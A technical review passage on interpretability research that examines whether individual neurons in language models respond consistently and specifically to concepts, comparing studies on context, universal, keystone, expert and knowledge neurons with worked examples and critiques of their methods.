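Some single neurons scored very well, including one that fires on French text, one that fires on Go code, and one that fires on documents from the US patent office. The probes used each neuron's average activation over a whole passage, which cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. The researchers therefore also recorded activations token by token, and the neurons seemed to respond to the context in general.

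They also set these neurons to zero one at a time and measured the loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase on French passages was 0.2%. A neuron that detects a concept well in a large model may therefore have very little effect on the output by itself.

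These context neurons are the best evidence for dedicated neurons, but they respond to an unusual kind of concept. A passage's language is a property of nearly every token in it, whereas rain is a property of only a few words. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that features as widespread as language would be important enough to justify a whole neuron. Even the context neurons don't match their concepts exactly. Many of the code neurons don't fire on comments inside code, and the French neuron fires on French names in text that is not French. The researchers call these neurons seemingly monosemantic. They think it would be extremely hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one concept, because it may also respond to something so rare that no sample reveals it.

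Other neurons matched the researchers' categories only partly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the neuron they found for passive verbs fires on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles, so it is consistent but not very specific. A neuron they found for verbs in general has the opposite problem, since it fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. A study that defined its concept as "verbs" would record those misses as inconsistency, although they follow a clear grammatical rule.

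A neuron can also have a high F1 score without being specific to a concept, if the concept is rare. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of research paper titles, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest came from section headings. Suppose titles make up one token in 1,000, and a neuron fires on 99% of title tokens and 0.1% of the others. About half of its firings will be false alarms, but in a test set with equal numbers of title tokens and other tokens, only about 0.1% will be.

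Larger models had cleaner neurons for some features but not for others. Facts about people, for example, had a good single neuron only in the larger models. For other features, Gurnee and colleagues think that a larger model may replace one neuron with several narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting on the internet. The large model's best single neuron for text in capitals would then detect it less well than the small model's.

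### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron reflects something real about language, it should reappear when researchers retrain the same model from different random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

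With so many candidates, some will match well by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons with random weights, which roughly amounts to a rotation and removes any special role of single neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and the bar marks the mixed version. If a neuron's best match in each model correlates at 0.8 and its best match among the mixtures at 0.25, its excess is 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal when the excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

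By this standard, 1.23% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal, as were 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The baseline resembles the random directions in the BERT study, and a minority of neurons clearly exceed it. These are true MLP neurons, so the result fits the theory that the activation function gives single neurons some special status.

Universal neurons also look more like detectors than other neurons do. Their input is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The inputs of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

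The most common family of universal neurons fires on a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fires on the letter itself and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token or to the position in the text. Neurons like these would not reflect the shared meaning of "rained" and "drizzle". Gurnee and colleagues also found many neurons for topics, including one for places in Canada and one for medical text, but these are harder to identify automatically, so their share is uncertain.

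A neuron that recurs across models trained from different random seeds does not necessarily respond reliably to a concept. Two neurons in different models can correlate strongly and still both fail to activate on the same prompts about rain. A neuron without a counterpart in another model may still be reliable, because the other model may have distributed the same function across its neurons differently.

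Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used five million tokens of text to study five GPT-2 Small models at different points in training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000. The final figure would have been 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

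Nandan and colleagues also found that ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 Small can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication. We don't yet know whether universal neurons become rarer in larger models, because finding out would require training a large model several times from different seeds.

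### Several meanings for one neuron

Newer methods drop the idea that a neuron's top passages must share one theme. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a procedure that sorts them into groups first:

1. Run the model over web text in excerpts of 512 tokens, average the neuron's activation over each excerpt, and sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and group the vectors into five clusters.
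3. Show a language model the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active words highlighted, and ask for a short description.

OpenAI's automatic method marked neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. But PRISM gave the same neuron descriptions that included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

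The procedure always returns five descriptions per neuron, however many concepts the neuron responds to, so it measures polysemanticity by how much the descriptions differ. For Llama 3.1 8B, five descriptions of one neuron were often hardly more alike than five descriptions taken from different neurons.

The evaluation partly removes the blind spot because it starts from the described concept. A language model writes ten new texts that contain the concept, and the score (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen one activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control text does. The AUC is 0.5 for a neuron that responds equally to both kinds of text and 1 if every concept text activates the neuron more than every control text. The test covered 60 neurons in each model, from early, middle and late layers.

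| Description tested | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Best of five borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | not tested |
| Average of five borrowed from other neurons | 0.52 | not tested |

Taking the best of five descriptions raises the score, since even descriptions borrowed from other neurons reach 0.65 that way. GPT-2 XL's 0.85 is well above this, so many of its neurons probably respond fairly reliably to at least one real concept. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker. Its best-of-five score of 0.71 is only slightly above the control from GPT-2 XL, and its average of 0.52 is close to chance. A typical description of a Llama neuron did not predict which new texts would activate it, even though the description came from texts that activated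 the neuron strongly.

Part of this may come from the method. Averaging over up to 512 tokens dilutes the response of a neuron that fires on a single word. The sampling also covers only the positive end of the activation range, but Llama 3.1 8B has a gated MLP, whose neurons can respond strongly with negative activations. Another limit goes back to the BERT study. As *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges, descriptions depend on the corpus, which may lack the texts that would show what else a neuron does.

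*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) clusters explanations instead of texts. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a neuron most and writes a broad explanation, which a second step splits into single conditions such as "fires on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm then merges conditions that mean nearly the same thing, and each cluster counts as one meaning. The system rewrites each explanation up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations.

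The 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings each in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Neurons that fire often may well have more meanings than those that fire rarely, so these averages may not describe a typical neuron.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate meaning. An earlier method described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American university towns. Liu and colleagues give it three meanings: the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns of any kind. These are wider and narrower versions of one idea. Another neuron has six meanings, but all concern program code, such as comment symbols, unfinished code and the plus signs that mark added lines. By the usual definition, a polysemantic neuron responds to *unrelated* concepts, and it is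 doubtful that either neuron does.

Even the refined explanations predicted activations only moderately well. Their average correlation with the actual values ranged from 0.39 in one layer of Llama to 0.66 in one layer of Gemma, which corresponds to 15% to 44% of the variance. PRISM's descriptions also fitted Llama's neurons less well than GPT-2 XL's.

Clustering the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can show that it responds to more than one concept, but it doesn't show which passages about a concept fail to activate the neuron. Finding those requires testing the neuron on texts chosen because they contain the concept.

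### Neurons that are highly active on everything

Neuron 5 in the rain example was active on all three rain prompts and also on the recipe. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found real units like this in 19 open models and named them keystone neurons. They use "neuron" broadly, for every row or column of the weight matrices in attention and the MLP, so some of the units are MLP neurons before the nonlinear function, and others are coordinates of what a block adds to the residual stream.

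One study gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a coding task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the size of each unit's activation over the whole response and selected the most active fraction of units in each part of the model. They kept only the units selected for all four prompts, then switched off more and more of them, starting with the most active, until the model broke down.

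In Llama 3.1 8B, this took 30 units out of 1,245,184. In most of the models, the keystone neurons made up less than 0.2% of all units. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the sets of keystone neurons they found for each model had an average Jaccard similarity between 0.74 and 0.97, depending on the model. For two random sets of 30 units from Llama 3.1 8B, the expected similarity is about 0.00001. The prompt groups reused the same instructions for the maths problems, which made them less varied, but that can hardly explain an overlap so far above chance.

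Setting the keystone neurons to zero reduced every model's score to zero on tests of all four skills, while switching off the same number of random units usually did much less damage. The general-knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped producing usable answers, which is a general failure unrelated to any particular concept.

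Keystone neurons therefore satisfy three of the four claims in the assumption. They respond on every prompt, form nearly the same set each time, and have a very large effect on the output, but they are not specific to one concept. A researcher who ranked units by their average activation on rain prompts would find many keystone neurons near the top, and ablating them would ruin the model's ability to write about rain. This is one reason studies of factual knowledge use raw activation as a baseline for other methods.

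Subtracting each unit's average activation on control prompts mostly keeps always-active units from ranking too high. Suppose an always-active unit averages 9.0 on control prompts and 9.1 on rain prompts, while a rain neuron averages 0.1 and 2.0. The rain neuron ranks below the always-active unit by raw activation but above it by difference, because its activation rises by 1.9 rather than 0.1.

Dividing the difference by the unit's usual spread, as Wilam does, can bring some of the always-active units back into the results. Ji and colleagues found that keystone neurons vary little relative to their average. If a unit with a baseline of 9.0 has a standard deviation of 0.02, a rise to 9.1 is an increase of five standard deviations. The model may also depend on these small variations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, holding the keystone neurons at their average value for a response reduced every score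 to zero, as did switching them off.

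## Drawing the prompts again and changing their setting

To test whether a concept has a stable set of neurons, a researcher can select the set twice, from two separate samples of prompts, and compare the lists. If both samples are short stories about rain, matching lists show that the samples were large enough to give a repeatable result. To learn whether the neurons respond to rain in general or only to stories about rain, the researcher has to compare the list from stories with one from another kind of text about rain, such as weather reports.

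### Expert neurons in fresh samples

The expert-neuron method comes from *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), which treats every unit in a network as a possible detector. The method reduces a unit's activations over a sentence to one number and scores the unit by its average precision. Fedzechkina and colleagues used this method and first checked whether they would find the same experts with new sentences.

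For each concept in 50 pairs of words, they had language models write a pool of 7,000 sentences. They drew eight random samples from each pool, found the experts in GPT-2 for each sample, and compared the sets. The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.8. Larger samples gave slightly higher overlap, but the gains were small beyond 300 sentences, and it made little difference which model had written the sentences. Chance can't explain an overlap this high, because two random selections would reach 0.8 only if each contained about 89% of the model's units.

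The sets are therefore repeatable, but a unit can be in every set and still miss most sentences about its concept. Suppose a unit gives its highest activations to 80 of the 400 sentences that contain the concept and responds at random to all the others. With 1,000 control sentences, its average precision is about 0.5, the lowest threshold for counting a unit as an expert. The unit would come close to being selected in every sample, although it detects only a fifth of the concept sentences. Stricter thresholds exclude such units, but even a unit thatَ passes a threshold of 0.7 can miss about half of those sentences.

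*NeST* (2026) reports similar repeatability for "safety neurons", which a classifier selects because they separate harmful prompts from benign ones. When the researchers replaced one collection of harmful prompts with another, the selected sets overlapped by more than 90% in most models. They kept the same benign prompts, so half of the comparison did not change. When they kept all the prompts and changed only the classifier's random seed, the average Jaccard similarity was 77%, with values near 90% for two Llama models and between 63% and 74% for Qwen 2.5 and Phi models. Some of the disagreement between lists of neurons therefore comes from the selection method rather than from differences in how the model responds to the prompts.

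### What related concepts share

If expert neurons reflect meaning, concepts with similar meanings should share more of them. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They computed the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of expert neurons in each pair, then the rank correlation between these scores and the human ratings. The correlation was 0.70 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 in one with a billion and 0.79 in one with 12 billion. Agreement between human raters is 0.84.

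They also compared categories with their members. In the largest model, 42% of the experts shared by "cat", "dog", "cheetah" and "horse" were also experts for "animal". The figure fell to about 1% when they replaced the four animals with a random mixture of words from other categories, such as "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red", and to 8% when they used words from a single other category, such as clothes. Across ten categories, the share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports.

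These results don't separate a concept from its name. The instruction for writing the sentences required the model to refer to the concept only by its name, and the published examples for "poppy" all contain "poppy" or "poppies". A neuron that responds to the written word "poppy" but not to other descriptions of the flower would therefore qualify as an expert.

The result for categories is better evidence, because a neuron that responds only to the word "cat" can't also be an expert for "horse". But sentences about cats and horses share other words, such as "fur", "tail" or "animal", and a neuron for any of those could be an expert for all four. The correlation with human ratings has the same problem, since people write about similar things in similar words. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the same sentences gave no significant correlation at the first checkpoint, after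 a single training step. The models had to learn something to produce the overlap, but what they learned could still be a set of responses to shared words.

In this study, "neuron" also covers more than the hidden units of MLP blocks. Fedzechkina and colleagues included the outputs of the attention layers and of the MLP blocks, although they found most of the experts in the MLP layers.

### Generating prompts at measured rates

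Wilam objects to both of the usual ways to collect prompts. Handwritten templates keep everything around the concept the same, so the result may apply only to those templates. Passages from a corpus vary in uncontrolled ways, so nobody can say what population they represent. He proposes generating prompts in which everything except the concept varies at a known rate.

Program code suits this approach because a parser can determine exactly what each word is doing. Wilam's concepts are 188 constructs of the language Python, such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`. His model is OpenCoder-1.5B. For each construct, the procedure is as follows:

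1. Draw eight skeletons. A skeleton fixes the construct's own structure, such as what a loop runs over and what its body does.
2. Place each skeleton in 90 settings, which vary the subject of the program, the amount of code before the construct, and whether the construct stands inside a function. This gives 720 prompts.
3. Fill in names and numbers at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.
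4. Build 720 control prompts in which the construct's token appears out of its role, for example inside a comment.
5. Standardise each neuron's activation by its usual mean and spread, and subtract the average over the controls from the average over the concept prompts.
6. Do all of this a second time with the same skeletons but new names and surroundings.

For neuron $i$, the result of the fifth step is

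$$p_i = \bar z_i(\text{concept}) - \bar z_i(\text{control})$$

The construct's profile is the list of all 147,456 such values. If a neuron averages 2.5 on loops and 0.5 on the controls, its entry is 2, which means the loop raises its activation by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than the token alone does. The construct's set is the 5% of neurons with the largest entries, 7,373 in all.

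The two draws gave nearly identical profiles, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. Part of this agreement does not come from learning, since in a copy of the network with random weights the two draws still agreed at about 0.71, and the sets overlapped by 0.28, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. A random network also responds in a fixed way to whatever the two samples of prompts share, so a researcher who finds a repeatable set should compare it with an untrained model before concluding that the model has learned the concept.

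The sets were less repeatable than the profiles. In the trained model, two draws typically shared 84% of their neurons, so about 1,200 of the 7,373 changed. Cosine similarity depends mostly on a profile's largest entries, which barely changed. But many neurons were near the cutoff for the set, where a tiny change can add or remove a neuron.

Wilam also found that, in a subset of 31 constructs, a median of 56 of the 720 prompts was enough to produce a profile with a cosine of 0.99 to the full profile. If prompts vary independently, this implies that a profile from one loop and one control would have a cosine of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with the full profile. That fits the theoretical prediction for superposition, in which single prompts differ noticeably but averages over many prompts agree.

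### A different mixture of contexts

Because Wilam logged every choice behind every prompt, he could recompute a profile for a different mixture of contexts by giving some prompts more weight and others less. To judge the size of a change, he used the distance between two profiles:

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

The distance between the two draws, about 0.17 at a cosine of 0.986, serves as the unit of noise. Changing the mixture moved a profile by a median of 2.34 units, and only 4 of the 188 constructs stayed within one unit. The neurons for a construct therefore depend on the contexts it appears in, which is expected if some neurons detect a concept only in certain settings.

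The shift is real but modest, with a median cosine of 0.91 between the original and reweighted profiles. The unit of noise is also smaller than it would be for two fully independent samples, because both draws use the same eight skeletons and differ only in surface details. Wilam acknowledges that this makes the unit too small for confidence intervals, so he calculates those by resampling the skeletons.

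### One token in two roles, one role in two tokens

In Python, "for" can start a loop or appear inside a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list. The sets for these two roles shared only about 25% of their neurons, compared with 87% for two draws of loop prompts and 5% by chance. The sets for "if" as a statement and "if" inside an expression shared 27%.

These figures are low partly because the method subtracts the controls. A neuron that responds equally to every "for" ends up with an entry near zero, so it can't be in either set. The 25% is the overlap in what the two roles add to the token, which is smaller than the overlap in all the neurons that respond. On average, about a fifth of the controls for such constructs also contain the token in its other role, so the subtraction removes some of what the two roles have in common.

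The opposite comparison keeps the role and changes the token. An indented loop and an unindented loop do the same thing but start with different tokens. Their sets shared 49% of their neurons, out of a possible maximum of about 84% given the noise between draws. In twelve constructs with this property, the overlap was between 44% and 71% of its maximum. If the neurons depended only on the role, these figures would be near 100%. Indented code also has different code around it, so the token isn't the only difference.

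Single neurons were not very specific either. Wilam counted how many of the sets for 169 constructs each neuron belonged to. Among neurons that belonged to many sets, the loop's neurons appeared at up to five times the average rate. The loop's neurons also appeared in all 24 layers. Constructs of the same type tended to share neurons. The 69 types of exception, which are Python's error signals, formed their own clusters, as did the 12 types of warning. But statements did not separate from expressions, a basic distinction in Python's grammar.

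### Removing the selected neurons

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wilam zeroed all the neurons in a construct's set and measured the loss at positions where the grammar determines the next token, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line. Only 16 constructs have such positions. Zeroing their neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing a random set of the same size, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.70. An extra 0.40 nats reduces the probability of the required token by about a third.

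The effect was above the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but only 8 had a larger effect than every one of 320 random sets. The largest effect was 5.95 nats, for `try`, a statement that handles errors.

This is good evidence that the sets as a whole matter to the output, but not that they matter specifically to their own construct. The random sets were the same size but didn't have the same tendency to serve many constructs, so removing 5% of a model's neurons could do more damage merely because those neurons are widely used. A stronger test would remove the neurons for `try` and measure the loss at positions that depend on other constructs.

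The study also covers one small code model and one programming language, and it has one author. Most of the prompts are short, with a median of 55 tokens. For eight compound statements, including the `for` loop, the controls contained a different mix of other constructs from the concept prompts. Correcting for this moved the `for` loop's profile by 2.95 units of noise but barely changed its set of neurons. For `with`, another of the eight, the correction changed both the profile and the set.

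### Fresh documents, other subjects and other formats

Larger models show a similar pattern for concepts as broad as a school subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* covers nine groups of texts, including medicine, mathematics, code and Chinese, and six models with up to 35 billion parameters. The researchers scored each neuron by how much it adds to the residual stream across a collection of texts. The score combines the neuron's activation, the length of its output vector and the weight the model gives to the neuron's expert. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer using 64 documents, and repeated the selection with another 64.

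Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. The format of the text mattered almost as much as its subject. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary passages on the same subject shared only 35%, while two samples within one format shared 61% to 67%. Someone who used exam questions to find "the medicine neurons" would miss most of the neurons that the same method selects from medical prose. Differences in content may explain some of this gap, because the two formats came from different datasets and the multiple-choice questions for mathematics included some on science.

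These overlaps are on the same scale as Wilam's, on which the Jaccard similarity of 0.8 for expert neurons would be 89%.

| Models | What differs between the two selections | Shared neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-1.5B | Names and surrounding code | 84% | 5% |
| OpenCoder-1.5B | The token that starts a `for` loop | 49% | 5% |
| OpenCoder-1.5B | The role of "for" | 25% | 5% |
| Six mixture-of-experts models | Documents on the same subject | 58–74% | 6% |
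| Six mixture-of-experts models | Format, with the same subject | 35% | 6% |
| Six mixture-of-experts models | Subject | 15–24% | 6% |

In both studies, changing the setting removes far more neurons from the list than drawing a new sample of prompts does, but the lists still share several times as many neurons as expected by chance. The two studies are only loosely comparable because Wilam subtracts a control and the other study does not. Without that subtraction, neurons that are active on all text count as shared, which may account for much of the 15% to 24% overlap between subjects.

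Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, tried to build consistency into the selection itself. For each token, they measured how far a neuron pushes in the direction of its block's total output:

$$e = a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot \hat d)$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output vector and $\hat d$ is the direction of the block's output, scaled to length one. A neuron's score is the lower end of a confidence interval for the average of $e$, so an erratic neuron scores lower than a steady one with the same average. The top 1% of MLP neurons for code, mathematics and Wikipedia text had a three-way Jaccard similarity of only 0.085, compared with 0.264 for units in the attention layers.

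In large samples, this score rewards consistency much less than it seems to, because the penalty for variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. If a neuron's contribution has a standard deviation five times its average, the penalty removes only about 8% of its score after 10,000 tokens. The ranking then mostly reflects average contribution, so a neuron that is inactive on most prompts can still rank near the top.

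### The same prompts at different points in training

A list of neurons can also become outdated as the model trains. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked the sets of neurons for his constructs through 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. The model's loss at the positions fixed by grammar stopped falling within the first 4% of that period. But the sets for all 169 constructs in the comparison were still changing at the last checkpoint, and only 14% of the neurons in a set at 84 billion tokens were still in it at the end.

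The model had also stopped depending on the old neurons. At the end of training, removing the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, a difference that was not statistically clear. Although the neurons that responded most strongly to the concept changed, a linear classifier applied to the model's activations still distinguished the concept prompts from the controls with a median accuracy above 99% at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam tested it.

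Of the neurons that left a set, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set, so new neurons were not steadily replacing old ones. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can respond to a construct, with a different selection prominent at each checkpoint. For the indented and unindented loops, however, the overlap clearly rose during training, from 44% to 59% of its maximum, so the neurons came to depend more on the role and less on the token.

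Results from other models are less dramatic. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that sets of expert neurons in Pythia changed less between checkpoints as training went on. In the mixture-of-experts models, the rankings of neurons by importance at neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.94 during pretraining, and above 0.99 during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A monitor built on specific neurons therefore needs checking again whenever the developer continues training, but research on a finished model is unaffected because its weights are fixed.

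### One word in five framings

The studies above compare lists of neurons. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, instead measured how a word's hidden state (the residual stream at its position) changes with the sentence before it, using 23 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They did not examine single neurons.

They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt that asks the model to think of the concept, and then in five prompts that direct it to the concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. For word $w$ and framing $\tau$, the displacement is

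$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

where $r$ is the hidden state and $\tau_0$ is the neutral prompt. If a framing affected every concept in the same way, all the displacements would be equal. They were not. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report this, no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variance among them.

That figure leaves out any shift that all the words share, because variance is measured around the average. Another of their measurements shows that this shared shift is large. The displacements typically lay 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart. A framing therefore moves all words partly in the same direction and each word partly in its own.

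The relations between concepts were more stable, but only in the sense that they were similar across models. For each model, Hu and colleagues made a table of how similar every word's hidden state is to every other's, then compared the tables. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at corresponding depths. The displacements also followed a common pattern, and the researchers could use the pattern in one model to predict how words would move in another better than chance. Because these comparisons are between models that read the same prompts, they don't show that "rain" stays equally close to "snow" when the framing changes within one model.

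For a neuron that reads the residual stream with weights $w_{\text{in}}$, a displacement $\phi$ changes its input by $w_{\text{in}} \cdot \phi$, apart from the effect of rescaling. The common part of the shift changes this input equally for every word, so a researcher can remove it by using controls in the same framing, but the part specific to each word remains. This word-specific part was larger for abstract words, whose displacements lay further from the average direction than those of concrete words, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Matched controls should therefore work less well for "hope" than for "carpet", although Hu and colleagues recorded no neurons that could confirm this.

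## Rewording the same fact

If prompts that share a concept activate the same neurons, rewordings of the same fact should too. Facts are convenient for testing this assumption because the answer does not depend on the wording. A model that knows the capital of Ireland should complete both "The capital of Ireland is" and "The city that serves as Ireland's capital is" with "Dublin".

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, express each fact, and that different prompts for the fact share these neurons. A prompt also activates neurons that respond to its particular words or grammar, but they expected those to differ between prompts if the prompts were varied enough. Their method therefore keeps only the neurons that most prompts share, which should remove the neurons that respond to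 particular words or grammar.

### How the search works

They searched BERT, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, for the neurons of 27,738 facts. The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset that covers relations such as "capital of" and "place of birth" and has about nine wordings for each. The search has four steps:

1. Leave the answer blank in each wording and record the probability that BERT assigns to the right word.
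2. Score every neuron at the blank by its contribution to that probability.
3. For each wording, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep the neurons that appear on more than 70% of the resulting lists. If a relation's facts do not average between two and five neurons, raise or lower the 70% by five points at a time until they do.

The score in the second step comes from a method called integrated gradients. It raises the neuron from zero to its actual activation $\bar a_i$ and adds up the change in the answer's probability $P$ along the way:

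$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha = P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$$

The second equality holds because the integral of a rate of change is the total change. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, and 0.45 with the neuron set to zero, the neuron's score is 0.15. The score is therefore how much ablating one neuron lowers the probability of the right answer on one prompt, apart from a small error because Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. A neuron with a high activation can score zero if its output doesn't change that probability.

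The average of 4.13 neurons per fact results from the fourth step, which fixes the number in advance, so it isn't a finding about BERT. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the search and recorded how far they had to adjust the 70% requirement. For six relations, the average final requirement ranged from 52% to 81%. At the original 70%, one relation averaged only 0.2 neurons per fact and another more than 10. So for some facts, almost no neurons appear on 70% of the lists, and the search finds a shared set only when the requirement is lowered to about half.

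### High activation picks out the wrong neurons

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same search using each neuron's activation instead of its attribution score. This applies the assumption literally, because it selects neurons that activate strongly on most wordings of a fact.

| | Selected by attribution | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
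| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Answer's probability when the neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Answer's probability when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web text with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on web text with only the subject | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

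The baseline neurons were consistent across rewordings but not specific to the fact. About half of the neurons the baseline selected for one fact were also selected for a fact with a different relation, such as a person's birthplace and a country's continent. They were 91% as active on random text as on text about the fact, so they resemble the keystone neurons that are highly active on everything. Setting them to zero hardly changed the answer, so consistently high activation did not identify the neurons that BERT uses for the fact.

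The neurons that attribution selected are much more specific. Two facts with different relations share only 0.09 of these neurons on average, although that is still about 200 times the overlap of two random sets of this size. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 on average, or 30%, so some "fact neurons" are probably tied to the relation rather than the individual fact.

The contrast between 29% and 1.47% is less informative than it looks, because attribution selects neurons by how much their removal lowers the answer's probability, so removing them was bound to lower it. The web texts are a more independent test because the search did not use them. For the capital of Ireland, the selected neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that calls Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one that calls it an iconic destination. The first should be higher,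 since the second sentence does not mention the capital. But the two sentences with the highest activations both contain the word "capital", so the neurons may be responding to the word rather than to the fact.

### A score for consistency

Dai and colleagues assumed that rewordings share neurons and used this to filter their lists. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested it instead. For a fact with $k$ wordings, let $N_i$ be the set of neurons that pass the attribution threshold for wording $i$. Their strict score is the Jaccard similarity extended to $k$ sets, which counts only neurons that belong to every set. Their relaxed score counts any neuron that belongs to at least two:

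$$CS = \frac{|\{n : n \text{ belongs to at least two of } N_1, \dots, N_k\}|}{|N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}$$

For example, three wordings might have the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {b, f, g}, which together contain seven neurons. Two of these, a and b, belong to more than one set, so the relaxed score is 2/7, or 0.29. No neuron belongs to all three, so the strict score is 0.

Chen and colleagues computed the relaxed score for 27,610 facts in three models, using three attribution methods for each. They called a fact consistent if it scored above 0.1, which is a very low threshold.

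| Model | Facts that all three methods class as inconsistent | Average score of consistent facts | Average score of inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77% | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 |

Even for the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, a fact's lists share few neurons. The model's average score over all facts is 0.05 to 0.06, so only about one in eighteen neurons on a fact's lists appears on more than one of them. Model size does not explain the trend in the table, because LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B differ by 22 percentage points despite being nearly the same size.

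Two of the supporting arguments add little. Chen and colleagues report a highly significant difference in score between consistent and inconsistent facts, but they had used a threshold on that same score to sort the facts into those groups. Splitting any set of numbers this way would produce such a difference. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker support than it seems, since all three are versions of integrated gradients.

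### How much the thresholds could explain

Chen and colleagues compare lists that correspond to the third step of the original search, before the filter removes unshared neurons. Dai and colleagues expected false positives at that stage. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and each wording's list contains the same four neurons plus five that appear on no other list. The nine lists then contain 4 + 45 = 49 different neurons, so the relaxed score is 4/49, or 0.08. The fact would count as inconsistent even though four neurons appear on every list. For the score to fall to 0.03, each list would need about 14 unshared neurons.

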